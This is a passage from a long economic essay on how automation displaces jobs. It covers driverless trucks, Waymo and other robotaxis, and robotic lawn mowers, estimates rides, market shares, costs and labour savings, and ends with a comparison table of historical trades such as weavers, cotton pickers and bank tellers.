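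Drivers have meanwhile become harder to hire. The federal government has cracked down on commercial licences for foreign nationals and put new emphasis on drivers' English. Benjamin Fong points to rising wages and high prices for freight booked at short notice. He attributes both mainly to carriers leaving the market, since demand has not grown much. When the bracero programme ended, growers could replace the lost workers with machines only if a working machine already existed for their crop. Driverless trucks exist, but a carrier that lost fifty drivers this year could not have bought fifty driverless trucks to replace them.

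When drivers are scarce, a driverless truck that takes a route a carrier could not staff displaces nobody at first, but it may still hold down the wage increase that would have drawn people back into the trade. Fong sees the present shortage as a chance for drivers to unionise and expects automation to come too slowly to take that chance away.

### How many doublings to half of long-haul work

A fleet of a few dozen trucks can seem either negligible or about to explode. Counting doublings helps to judge which. The number needed is:

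n = log₂(s × J / (d × F))

J is the number of long-haul jobs, s is the share of them that driverless trucks would take over, d is the number of drivers one driverless truck replaces, and F is the size of the present fleet.

Viscelli's estimate puts J at about 300,000. Aurora's count of 25 trucks in July 2026 is a high starting value for F, because most of them had an observer. The calculation excludes Kodiak's oilfield trucks because they do different work.

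The value of d is the main assumption. Federal rules limit a driver to 70 hours of work in eight days, or about 61 hours a week. A driverless truck that runs 16 hours a day covers 112 hours a week, nearly as much as two drivers. If bad weather kept it parked 40 percent of the time, it would run about 67 hours, slightly more than one driver. The table therefore uses both one and two as values of d. Its figures also hold the amount of long-haul freight constant and exclude any new local jobs.

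| Share of long-haul jobs | Drivers replaced per truck | Trucks needed | Doublings | Years if the fleet doubles every year | Years if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 | 30,000 | 10.2 | 10 | 20 |
| One tenth | 2 | 15,000 | 9.2 | 9 | 18 |
| Half | 1 | 150,000 | 12.6 | 13 | 25 |
| Half | 2 | 75,000 | 11.6 | 12 | 23 |

On these assumptions, driverless trucks would reach a tenth of long-haul work between about 2035 and 2047, and half between about 2038 and 2052. The starting count has only a modest effect on these dates. If Aurora reaches 200 trucks by the end of 2026, the estimate requires three fewer doublings. If the count includes only trucks without observers, and there were five in July, it requires 2.3 more.

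The speed of doubling matters far more. The number of tractors on American farms doubled about every 15 months between 1910 and 1920, then took more than five years to double in the 1920s. Aurora's fleet grew from five trucks to 25 in nine months, doubling about every four months, but a small fleet can double quickly because it needs only a few more trucks. Later doublings depend on new production lines, since Roush would need 30 years to build 30,000 trucks at 1,000 a year. Aurora plans to start making its third generation of equipment with the supplier Aumovio in the second half of 2027.

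Aurora's target is 30,000 trucks by 2030, equal to a tenth of long-haul jobs at one driver per truck. To get there from 200 trucks at the end of 2026, the fleet would have to double every six or seven months for four years, about twice as fast as farm tractors spread in their best decade. Aurora fell far short of its 2025 target, so 30,000 trucks by 2030 looks unlikely, but a few thousand looks plausible.

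If growth stayed exponential, most of the job losses would come at the end. Going from a tenth of long-haul work to half takes only 2.3 doublings. During that period, the number of long-haul drivers would fall by about 22 percent a year if the doublings came every year, roughly twice the rate of attrition. If they came every two years, it would fall by about 12 percent a year, which attrition could mostly absorb. In practice, the spread would probably slow as the easiest routes filled up. Even with yearly doubling, the effect on national employment figures would be barely visible for the first eight or nine years.

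## Taxi and ride-hailing drivers

Driverless taxis have spread much further than driverless trucks, and forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated them. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had written the 2003 paper on routine work with Autor, used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. They wrote that so many factors affect the turn that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind it. Google began building self-driving cars five years later. Levy and Murnane were largely right about the rules, which nobody has written out in full. Engineers instead used detailed maps and software that learned from examples how other road users behave.

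Industry leaders then made the opposite mistake and expected driverless cars too soon. In 2016 Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer promised in *Lyft Co-Founder* that driverless cars would provide "the majority of Lyft rides across the country" within five years. Slides that Emily Castor presented for the company set a target of one billion autonomous rides a year by 2025. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, the year of Zimmer's deadline. Waymo, the market leader, gave about 4 million rides in 2024, according to Contrary Research, and Quartz reports that its volume quadrupled in 2025. That makes roughly 16 million rides, less than 2 percent of Lyft's target.

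Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that "next year for sure" Tesla would have "over a million robo taxis on the road" (Inverse, *Tesla Autonomy Day*). Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Musk was planning to launch an unsupervised service in Austin by June. Tesla started carrying passengers there that June, but with a few cars and an employee in each.

### From Google's project to half a million rides a week

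Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo opened driverless rides to paying customers in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, almost twelve years after the work began. California allowed it to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco from August 2023.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 10,000 |
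| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 |

The 2024 figures come from Fortune (2024), those for early 2023 and February 2025 come from Human Progress, and the next two come from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Fortune reported the latest figure in November 2026.

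Growth in Waymo's rides has slowed. Rides rose twentyfold in the two years to February 2025, doubling every five and a half months, but then took eleven months to double from 250,000 to 500,000. The November figure is only a minimum, so it is a poor guide to growth since March. California's regulator publishes exact monthly counts, which began at 12,617 paid rides in August 2023, according to Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership*. By September 2026 the monthly total had reached 1,528,823, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). The monthly total was 50 percent higher than a year earlier, a pace that doubles rides about every 20 months, but the weekly average was only 8 percent above the weekly peak of the previous April.

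Waymo has been adding cities and served 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month* (2026). Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* lists 15 across all companies.

Waymo's American competitors have had more trouble. General Motors' Cruise stopped its service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis. According to The Economist's *Way more* (2025), Tesla's robotaxis in San Francisco still had a supervisor in the driver's seat in November 2025. Amazon's Zoox had not yet opened to the public there.

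The technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan and other Chinese cities (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached six months earlier.

### A small share of the country, a larger share of San Francisco

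Half a million rides a week is 26 million a year. To find what share of American taxi and ride-hailing trips that is, one can piece together the size of the market from older figures:

share = 52R / [(U / u) × (1 + 1/8)]

Uber provided about 1.3 billion trips in the United States in 2018, according to Newcomer and Chapman (2019), in *Uber Reports 3,000 Sexual Assault Claims Last Year*. If Uber has 70 percent of the ride-hailing market, which is a reasonable assumption, ride-hailing companies provide about 1.9 billion trips a year. Hall reports that ride-hailing carried nearly eight times as many trips as taxis and limousines in 2022, so including those brings the total to about 2.1 billion. Over a year, Waymo's rides at their weekly rate come to about 1.2 percent of that total.

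The true share could be higher. Waymo does not disclose its fleet sizes, and Herger raises the possibility of 4 million trips a month, which would give it about 2.3 percent of the national market. Quartz cites an S&P projection that robotaxis will make about 10 percent of US trips, presumably ride-hailing trips, by 2030. To get there from 1.2 percent, they would have to double their share every 16 months, somewhat faster than Waymo has been growing lately in California.

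Uber and Lyft together provide 25 million to 27 million trips a month in California, according to Donnelly, who cites the state regulator. Waymo's 1.53 million rides in September made up between 5 and 6 percent of the three companies' total.

Estimates of Waymo's share of the San Francisco market range from 15 to 27 percent. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) gives 27 percent, citing the data firm YipitData, and The Economist put the share at perhaps over a fifth in November 2025. Darth Sahara's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (August 2026) reports YipitData estimates of 15 percent in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, and describes Waymo's share as still rising. The figures probably cover different areas, perhaps the city alone in one case and the wider region in the other.

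The 2026 estimates also measure shares of rider spending rather than rides. The Economist found that a Waymo ride cost perhaps 20 to 40 percent more than an Uber or Lyft ride. If the difference is 30 percent, a 15 percent share of spending is about 12 percent of rides.

A rough count of trips also puts robotaxis' share of rides in San Francisco at about 12 percent. ITS International reported that the city had about 170,000 ride-hailing trips on a weekday in 2016, 12 to 15 times as many as taxi trips. Waymo provides 51,000 rides a day in California, but the state redacts where they happen. The estimate assumes that half are in San Francisco and that human drivers still provide as many rides there as in 2016. If a third of Waymo's rides were in the city, its share would be 9 percent, and if two-thirds were, it would be 16 percent.

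### Drivers' work and pay

The number of rides limits how many drivers Waymo can have displaced so far. A full-time driver who completes two trips an hour gives about 80 rides in a 40-hour week, so half a million rides a week would take about 6,250 full-time drivers across the country. The number of people affected could be larger because many drive part-time, or smaller because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home.

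Nobody has a firm count of the drivers. ITS International gives an estimate of 45,000 Uber and Lyft drivers in San Francisco. Richter's *Full Commercialization of Robotaxis Arrives in San Francisco* quotes the head of Cruise as saying in 2023 that there were over 10,000, "potentially, much more than that". These figures are far apart, and drivers can log in for as few hours as they like, so there is no reliable estimate of how many have left because of robotaxis.

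Taxi drivers had lost business to ride-hailing apps long before robotaxis began carrying paying passengers. By 2016 the apps had taken over most of the San Francisco market. Katharine Abraham and co-authors found that taxi drivers' earnings fell after ride-hailing arrived in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, while drivers in more heavily regulated markets lost less or nothing. The apps automated the dispatcher's job and made it easy for anyone with a car to compete, but a person still drove every passenger. Comparing taxi drivers' pay in 2010 and 2026 would therefore wrongly attribute losses caused by the apps to robotaxis. Only data from the last two or three years can isolate the effect of robotaxis.

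The number of people working for taxi and limousine firms in San Francisco grew by 7 percent in 2024 and their total pay by 14 percent, according to official data in The Economist, so average pay rose by about 6.5 percent. The number of ordinary taxi trips in the city held steady in 2025. The employment and pay figures leave out most Uber and Lyft drivers, who are self-employed and not on a firm's payroll.

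Gridwise, which makes an earnings-tracking app for drivers, has data on that larger group. It found that drivers in San Francisco earned 16 percent more in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier, before adjusting for inflation. The median price passengers paid stayed at $16.95, but the platforms' fee fell from $3.10 a trip to $1.64. In the five robotaxi cities that Gridwise studied, median fees fell from $2.61 to $2.25 a trip, while nationally they rose to $3.54. Bonuses in those cities nearly tripled to $1.43 a trip, although other incentive payments fell.

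One possible reason is that Uber and Lyft need short waiting times to compete with Waymo, so they pay more to keep drivers on the road. Gridwise warns that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other influences on a city's market. Quarterly earnings also depend on hours worked, so a driver can earn 16 percent more by working 16 percent longer.

Drivers in other cities appear to have fared worse. Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Platforms cut their fee rate there by only 3 percent, compared with 46 percent in San Francisco and 13 percent in Phoenix. An earlier report by Gridwise Analytics (2026) found that drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.3 percent in the five cities combined and by 2.6 percent nationwide.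 Drivers earned more per trip but waited longer between trips, and Quartz reports that their hourly base pay fell in three of the cities.

Uber customers who started using Waymo cut back on Uber only slightly more than their neighbours did, which suggests that Waymo was not simply taking Uber's customers. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared 268 Uber customers who took up Waymo in late 2025 with 9,493 who never rode in one. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent among the Waymo users and by 13.2 percent among the others. The Waymo users' trips on all ride-hailing services rose from an average of 22.8 to 25.3.

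This is weak evidence that robotaxis are harmless to drivers. The people who tried Waymo were unusually heavy users and may have been about to travel more, in which case their Uber trips might have risen without Waymo.

Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Automation*, dealt with this problem better. They used records from a large ride-hailing platform in Asia, where some customers asked for whichever came first, a robotaxi or an ordinary car. Which one they got depended on what was available nearby, so the assignment was close to random. Customers who got a robotaxi went on to take 23.2 percent more rides a week than those who got an ordinary car. Even their ordinary rides, on requests that did not include a robotaxi, rose by 10.2 percent.

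The second number matters more for employment. Extra robotaxi rides create no work for drivers, whereas mills needed weavers to make the extra cloth when cloth got cheaper. Drivers gain only if passengers also take more trips with them, and on this platform they did. But some of those extra trips came from competing apps, so one company's drivers gained partly at the expense of another's. Customers who used several apps also took fewer rides with the platform in districts its robotaxis did not serve. The study measures how one robotaxi ride changes one customer's habits, so it cannot show what happens to drivers' pay when thousands of robotaxis join a city's traffic.

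How a platform divides the work will also affect drivers. UCLA Anderson Review describes a model by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin in which a company runs its own robotaxis alongside human drivers. If the company manages the mix badly, drivers earn less and passengers get poorer service. For example, if it sends its robotaxis to the best fares, drivers wait longer and get shorter trips. Some drivers then quit, leaving too few when demand peaks.

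Drivers' accounts are bleaker than the averages. In Atlanta, members of a drivers' union share screenshots of shrinking earnings, but the union has no combined figures and accepts that fuel, insurance and maintenance costs may be partly to blame, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). In Wuhan, a taxi company petitioned the authorities in 2024 to restrict Baidu's cars because its drivers were losing income. These complaints are evidence that some drivers are losing work, but they do not show how much drivers as a whole have lost.

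Robotaxis have also created some jobs, such as cleaning, charging and repairing the cars. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that former Lyft drivers have taken some of this work. Fortune (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, points to jobs for fleet technicians and the crews who build charging stations. One depot worker can look after many cars in a shift, so a large fleet is unlikely to create as many jobs as it replaces.

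### What limits growth

A ride-hailing app can open in a new city almost as soon as it has signed up drivers. A robotaxi company usually has to map the streets in detail, test its cars with a person at the wheel, and then test them empty before carrying the public. It also needs depots, chargers and staff. Once a service is running, it can expand quickly into nearby areas. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

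The cost of the cars is another constraint. A robotaxi company bears the cost of its fleet even when the cars are idle, whereas Uber pays nothing for a driver's idle car. If a robotaxi costs $120,000, lasts five years and gives 20 rides a day, the car costs $3.29 per ride, before charging, cleaning, repairs and insurance. At 10 rides a day, it costs $6.58. Waymo has begun introducing a new model, the Ojai, and had about 300 of them in commercial service when it opened them to all riders in three cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026).

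Waymo's cars in California have been getting less busy. They drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, 18 percent more than in the second, while the number of rides fell by 3 percent. Hubbard reports that 47.9 percent of those miles were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or Waymo may have been using the cars to prepare for new territory. If the fleet outgrew demand, Waymo will have to cut its prices to keep growing, which would also make it a more serious competitor to human drivers.

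The need for remote staff is a smaller obstacle. Remote staff helped Waymo's cars in California 161,824 times in that quarter, or about four times per 100 rides, while the service gave over 44,000 rides a day. If each request took five minutes, the work would fill about 147 hours a day, or 18 eight-hour shifts. Waymo needs more people than that because requests come in clusters and a stopped car can block a street, but it needs far fewer than it would to drive the cars.

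Robotaxi companies need permission to operate from the state in some places and from the city in others, and getting it is often slow. In August 2026 California approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, up from the five where it had previously reported rides. Opponents elsewhere want to slow the spread of robotaxis, and Atlanta's drivers are asking for a cap on their number, a ban on airport pickups and a fund to retrain displaced drivers.

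Uber has joined them. It is working with unions for rules that would make platforms combine robotaxis with human drivers, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Ubers helomvändning*. Uber argues that a slower transition would protect drivers, but such a rule would also hurt Waymo, whose own app has no human drivers. Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, believes Uber's real motive is to hurt Waymo.

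In a spring 2026 survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, the USC Schaeffer Center found that a small minority used robotaxis and many doubted their safety. Waymo's collision rate in California has been falling. In the third quarter it was 6.0 per million miles, counting even the lightest contact, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data.

A company can still lose access to part of its market after a few mistakes. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

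The earlier pause, which lasted from May until the end of July, gives a rough indication of how many rides Waymo could lose. Weekly rides in California averaged about 288,000 in July and August, 13 percent below April's peak, though summer travel patterns may explain part of the drop. Most trips do not need a freeway, since the average ride is only 4.25 miles long. A 13 percent fall from September's level would leave Waymo with about 310,000 rides a week in the state, slightly fewer than in June.

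## Gardeners and groundskeepers

Frey and Osborne gave landscaping and groundskeeping workers a 0.95 probability of automation, higher than taxi drivers (0.89) or tree trimmers (0.77). Gardening was not among the 70 occupations they had judged by hand, so the 0.95 came from their classifier, which tended to give manual jobs high scores. The rating had some basis, though, because the Swedish company Husqvarna had been selling a robotic lawn mower since 1995.

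### Flat employment and a missed forecast

The United States had 1,205,800 landscaping and groundskeeping workers in 2008 and 1,205,200 in 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected 1,422,900 for 2018, 18 percent too high. Its later projection, starting from 2019, was 1,307,900 by 2029. The bureau's *Grounds Maintenance Workers* puts the number at 1,188,600 in 2025, almost exactly the 2019 level, so employment would have to grow by 2.4 percent a year to reach the 2029 projection. The bureau now expects 5 percent growth in total from 2025 to 2035.

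The 217,700 jobs missing in 2018 do not measure the effect of automation, because the projection was only a guess at how many jobs there would have been without new machines. It was probably too high for other reasons, since the bureau overestimated job growth across the economy and the housing crash left landscapers with fewer new gardens to lay out. Robots were also still rare. Husqvarna did not sell its millionth robotic mower until 2017, and Western Europe was the main market, according to Husqvarna Group's *Celebrating 1 million robotic lawn mowers on a growing market*.

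Flat employment doesn't prove that machines displaced nobody, either. Bigger ordinary mowers may have saved labour while the area of lawn grew.

Median pay was $18.82 an hour in May 2025, compared with $24.51 for all US workers, so a mowing robot has to be cheap to be worth buying. The bureau's figures imply that about 12 percent of all grounds maintenance workers leave the occupation each year, so employers could shrink the workforce quite fast without layoffs.

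### Which tasks have machines

Mowing is one duty among many. The table shows the state of automation in late 2026 for the main tasks.

| Task | State of automation |
|---|---|
| Mowing open grass | Robots on sale since 1995 |
| Watering | Timers and sensor-controlled sprinklers, in common use |
| Edging | Some new robotic mowers trim edges, but people do most of the work along walls and fences |
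| Clearing snow and leaves | A few robots on sale |
| Weeding | Small robots on sale for simple beds |
| Pruning hedges and shrubs | Research prototypes |
| Planting, mulching, removing branches | No robot in general use |
| Dealing with clients | Software handles bookings and bills, and people agree the work |

Pruning is harder to automate than mowing because a mower can treat every square metre of lawn alike, while a pruning robot has to adjust to each plant. A European research project called TrimBot2020 spent several years on a robot that could trim bushes and roses. The robot had to build a three-dimensional model of each plant before cutting.

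The effect on jobs depends on how much of the working day is spent mowing, which varies greatly between a golf course and a cottage garden. If mowing took 40 percent of all hours in the occupation, and robots did 80 percent of it on a quarter of sites, the work left for people would shrink by 8 percent (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25), or about 95,000 jobs. Over ten years that is 0.8 percent a year, which modest growth in demand could completely offset.

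### From boundary wires to cameras

For most of their history, robotic mowers needed a boundary wire. The owner or an installer pegged or buried it around the lawn and each flower bed, and the mower turned back when it sensed the wire's signal. Many models crossed the grass in random lines until they had covered it. The wire took hours to lay, and careless digging could cut it.

Newer robot mowers use satellite positioning, which a reference station corrects to within a few centimetres. Trees and tall buildings can block the signal, so manufacturers have added cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The Chinese brand TerraMow uses only three cameras and sells its mowers for €669 to €1,149, according to KrASIA's *China's robot lawn mowers flock to Europe as US import curbs bite*. Husqvarna Group reported that it launched 13 models without a boundary wire in 2025, its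 largest launch so far.

Sales of robotic mowers have risen sharply since the boundary wire became optional. Manufacturers shipped 1.992 million worldwide in 2025, 63.8 percent more than in 2024, according to data from the research firm IDC, reported by KrASIA. They also ship about 30 million conventional mowers a year, according to City News Service, so robots make up roughly 6 percent of the total thirty years after the first model.

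Europe is the largest market for robotic lawn mowers. *Robotic lawn mower market accelerates as AI navigation redefines landscaping*, a press release from Persistence Market Research, puts Europe at about 43 percent of sales and North America at about 30 percent. Such releases are a weak source, but Chinese customs data point the same way, with more than 40 percent of China's exports of these mowers going to the European Union, according to World Trade Scanner's *EU Poised to Launch Anti-dumping Probe into Chinese Robotic $144 Lawnmowers*. American lawns tend to be larger and need more powerful, more expensive machines.

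Sales of robotic mowers are a poor measure of job losses, because a robot displaces a gardener only if the household was paying one rather than mowing the lawn itself. Households that do pay a gardener can save a lot by switching. A lawn service that charges $45 a visit and comes 26 times a year costs $1,170 a year. A mower bought for €1,149 (about $1,340) that lasts five years and needs $150 of upkeep a year costs about $420 a year. The household compares the robot with the full price of the service, including the gardener's travel and overheads, so it may switch well before a landscaping firm would. The household still has to edge the lawn and trim the hedge, or pay someone to do so.

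### Hours saved on golf courses and campuses

The best evidence on labour comes from golf courses, where staff mow large areas of grass several times a week. A robotic mower for putting greens appeared at a New Orleans trade show in 2009. Ten years later, Brian Nettz, who ran the course at the Presidio Golf Club in San Francisco, estimated that five leased robotic greens mowers from Cub Cadet saved more than 70 hours of labour a week, according to SportsField Management's *Autonomous mowers in golf help cut costs* (2019). An employee still went out with each machine, but could rake bunkers while it mowed.

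Cub Cadet stopped making its autonomous greens mower in 2020, even though the machine saved its users a lot of work. The USGA, which governs American golf, wrote afterwards that course managers had no autonomous way to mow greens.

Robots then spread to rougher grass, with more than a dozen brands on the market. The Philadelphia Cricket Club runs about 30 Husqvarna mowers, which together cut the equivalent of a whole golf course each week, according to TurfNet's *Robots help redirect labor while also bringing increased expectations*. The Meadow Club in California has dropped two or three mowings a week, and its manager reports 45 hours freed for other work. In Britain, a greenkeeper told National Club Golfer that two people each spend four hours on the fairways three times a week, so robots could free 24 hours a week.

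These are all managers' own estimates of hours moved to other tasks, not of jobs lost. In Philadelphia, the staff now spend more time on greens and bunkers, and the manager, Dan Meersman, expects standards to rise permanently. Because mowing is cheaper, these clubs now buy more care for the same land, much as people bought curtains when cloth became cheaper. A club that had to cut its budget could hire fewer seasonal workers instead.

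Golf is also too small to affect the national figures much. The United States has about 16,000 courses. If each saved 70 hours of work a week and cut its staff to match, the occupation would lose 28,000 full-time jobs, or 2.4 percent of its total.

A four-year trial in Norway, Sweden, Finland, Iceland and Denmark, partly funded by Husqvarna, compared robotic with conventional mowing on golf courses. Husqvarna robots mowed one fairway and one stretch of rough at each of five courses for four hours a day. The USGA reports that the turf was acceptable in nearly all cases and sometimes better, with less clover and disease, but that ryegrass in the rough looked worse from August to October. The robots also created work, since someone had to change blades, program routes and bring electricity out to the course, which most clubs eventually did with solar panels.

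Robotic mowers save little on fuel. In a Virginia Tech trial over the 2018 and 2019 seasons, a robot used $41 of electricity per acre, compared with $50 of energy for a petrol push mower, according to OPE+'s *Robotic Mowers Save Landscapers Time and Money, Study Shows*. Stihl, which made the robot, published the results. Because the energy saving is only $9 an acre, nearly all the benefit has to come from lower wage costs.

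Some contractors use larger machines that travel with the crew. Turfscape used two mowers from the startup Scythe Robotics on a 60-acre university campus, according to a company case study in SportsField Management. The crew stayed on site to do the rest of the job.

### The sums for one mowing crew

To see whether a robot mower would pay for itself, suppose a contractor's three-person crew maintains office parks 40 hours a week for 30 weeks a year, and one of the three drives the mower. Travel, loading and breaks take 35 percent of the driver's time, leaving 780 hours of mowing. A robot does the mowing while the crew trims and clears up, but someone spends 100 hours a season unloading it, setting its boundaries and freeing it when it gets stuck. The net saving is 680 hours of labor a season.

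At the median wage plus 25 percent for payroll taxes and insurance, an hour of labour costs $23.53, so the robot saves about $16,000 a year in labour. If it costs $45,000 more than an ordinary mower and lasts five years, the extra cost is $9,000 a year. Interest, software and upkeep add $6,000 a year. The contractor therefore saves about $1,000 a year, a thin margin for an unfamiliar machine. The prices and hours are illustrative, but the table shows how easily the result changes.

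| Case | Labour saved per year | Extra machine cost per year | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage, 30-week season | $16,000 | $15,000 | +$1,000 |
| Wage of $14.98 an hour | $12,700 | $15,000 | −$2,300 |
| Wages 20 percent above the median | $19,200 | $15,000 | +$4,200 |
| 45-week season | $24,000 | $15,000 | +$9,000 |
| Enough work to use the robot half the time | $8,000 | $15,000 | −$7,000 |
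| One robot in 20 stolen each year, uninsured | $16,000 | $17,250 | −$1,250 |

Some landscaping workers do earn the lower wage, with a tenth making $14.98 an hour or less, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. Immigrants do much of this work, and landscaping firms are the heaviest users of the H-2B visa, which admits foreign workers for seasonal jobs outside farming. A good supply of these workers holds wages down and makes the robot a poor investment. If the supply shrank and wages rose by a fifth, the robot would easily pay for itself. Contractors could then switch to machines for mowing, as tomato growers did for harvesting when the bracero programme ended. For pruning and planting, they would be closer to the strawberry growers, who had no machine to replace the lost workers.

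Small firms gain the least from the robot. About 20 percent of grounds maintenance workers are self-employed, and a gardener working alone has no wages to save, so the robot helps only if the gardener can fill the free hours with new clients. A firm with one crew saves just over half of one worker's time over the season and may still need its third worker on most days. A firm with two crews could do without one worker or take on more properties.

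Theft is a bigger worry for robotic mowers that stay outdoors overnight, so many have PIN codes, alarms and trackers. Their blades are also a safety risk because the machines run unattended. Some German cities, including Cologne, have banned robotic mowing at night to protect hedgehogs, which rules out some of the hours when the mowers would be least in the way. Batteries are another hazard. CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard*, a notice from the US product safety regulator, lists five cases of overheating and two fires, with no injuries.

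Varied terrain may be the largest obstacle for contractors. Golf course staff work on a single site, so they set up the robots once and leave them there, but a crew that visits ten properties a day has to deal with different kerbs, slopes and parked cars at each one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted in 2022 that a co-creator of the robotic vacuum cleaner doubted that robotic mowers would adapt easily to commercial properties. The Scythe machines show that some can, at least on a campus.

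### Import rules and humanoid robots

Trade policy has also begun to affect the pace of automation. In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), put new foreign-made mobile robots on its list of devices that threaten national security. The law firm Cooley (2026) reads the definition as applying to robotic mowers, because the definition covers networked robots over 4.4 pounds that sense their surroundings and steer themselves. Chinese makers regard the rule as a ban on their new models. Husqvarna was the first robot company to win a conditional exemption, for four new mower platforms, according to Evertiq's *Husqvarna undviker förbud* (2026).

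European duties on Chinese mowers may also raise prices, with a decision due in January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/142* (2026) cites an estimate, from a complaint led by a Husqvarna subsidiary, that a fair price for these mowers would be 21 to 57 percent higher than the export price.

The American rule also covers humanoids, which interest forecasters because a robot with hands could in principle use a gardener's shears and spade. When Elon Musk presented Tesla's Optimus in October 2024, he said it would be able to mow the lawn. People remotely controlled some of the robots' actions at the event. Early paid work for humanoids was indoors and much simpler. Agility Robotics' Digit began moving plastic containers in a Georgia warehouse in 2024, on a flat floor and along a fixed route.

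The need for supervision may do more than price to keep humanoid robots out of gardens. A humanoid that cost $15,000 a year to own and run, like the mower above, would also have to save 680 hours of labour a year to pay for itself. At half a person's speed, it could do that by working about 45 hours a week over a 30-week season. But it would save no labour if a gardener had to watch it, so it would have to work unsupervised, in rain and on soft ground, without cutting down the wrong plant.

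## What set the pace, and why forecasts ran ahead of it

The number of jobs a machine threatened usually held steady or grew for decades after the machine first went on sale. Once that number began to fall, half the jobs often disappeared within ten to twenty years.

| Trade | First working machine | First commercial use | Jobs start to fall | Years for jobs to halve | Main brake | Who bore the loss |
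|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British handloom weavers | 1785 | Early 1800s | About 1831 | 9 | Crude looms, cheap hand labour | Weavers, first through lower pay |
| US farm workers (tractors) | 1892 | 1900s | About 1940 | 21 | Early tractors did only some jobs, low wages | Tenants, and farmers' children who moved away |
| US cotton pickers | 1928 | 1940s | About 1950 | 9 | Fragile machines, hand weeding | Southern sharecroppers and seasonal pickers |
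| California canning-tomato pickers | Late 1950s | Late 1950s | About 1965 | 5 | Unsuitable tomatoes, plentiful braceros | Seasonal pickers |
| US telephone operators | 1889 | 1890s (AT&T: 1919) | After 1970 | 13 | Reorganisation, small exchanges, more calls | Older operators, and young women seeking a first job |
| US elevator operators | 1892 | About 1900 (office towers: 1950) | About 1950 | 16 | Busy buildings still needed staff | Operators, especially in New York |
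| US bank tellers | About 1970 | About 1970 | About 2008 | 19 | New branches | Tellers at closed branches, and would-be recruits |
| US cashiers | 1980s | 1980s | About 2019 | Over 30 | Theft, slow shoppers | Mostly would-be recruits so far |
| US truck drivers | 2016 | 2024 | No fall yet | – | Proving safety, building trucks | Nobody measurable |
| US taxi and ride-hailing drivers | 1987 | 2020 | No fall measured | – | City-by-city launches, cost of cars | Some drivers report less work |
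| US gardeners | 1995 | 1995 | No fall yet | – | Robots mostly just mow, low pay | Nobody measurable |

The halving times are rough. Those for farm workers and telephone operators are based on the average rate of decline over several decades, and those for tellers and cashiers assume the recent rate continues. The cotton figure is for the share of the crop picked by hand. The tomato figure assumes a constant harvest size and a five-year switch to machines.

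Writers on automation explain the pace of job displacement in five main ways: machines do only some of a job's tasks, they cost too much compared with wages, employers have to reorganise work around them, laws or unions obstruct their use, or demand grows fast enough to keep people employed. Each explanation fits only some of these trades.

### Unfinished tasks and growing demand

Elevator operators kept their jobs until an elevator could serve a busy office building unattended. Farmers kept horses until tractors could work between rows of crops. Gardeners still do the pruning and planting, and there are about as many of them as in 2008.

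Bank tellers are an exception, because cash machines never took over their whole job but they have been losing jobs since 2008, partly because customers no longer need the branch. The tasks a machine leaves undone also protect only the jobs of the people needed to do them. Tomato harvesters still carried workers to sort the fruit, and dial exchanges still needed operators for long-distance calls, yet each machine eliminated roughly half of the jobs where employers adopted it.

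Growing demand explains the long plateaus in employment, keeping telephone operators, tellers, cashiers and American factory weavers in work for decades after the first machines arrived. Demand for cloth also grew in Britain, but this did not help handloom weavers once factories were making the extra cloth. Farm output also rose, but too slowly to offset the saving in labour.

Truck driving is a weak test of this. The number of drivers has grown since 2008, but a few dozen driverless trucks could not have displaced enough of them to show up in national figures.

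### Costs, reorganisation and law

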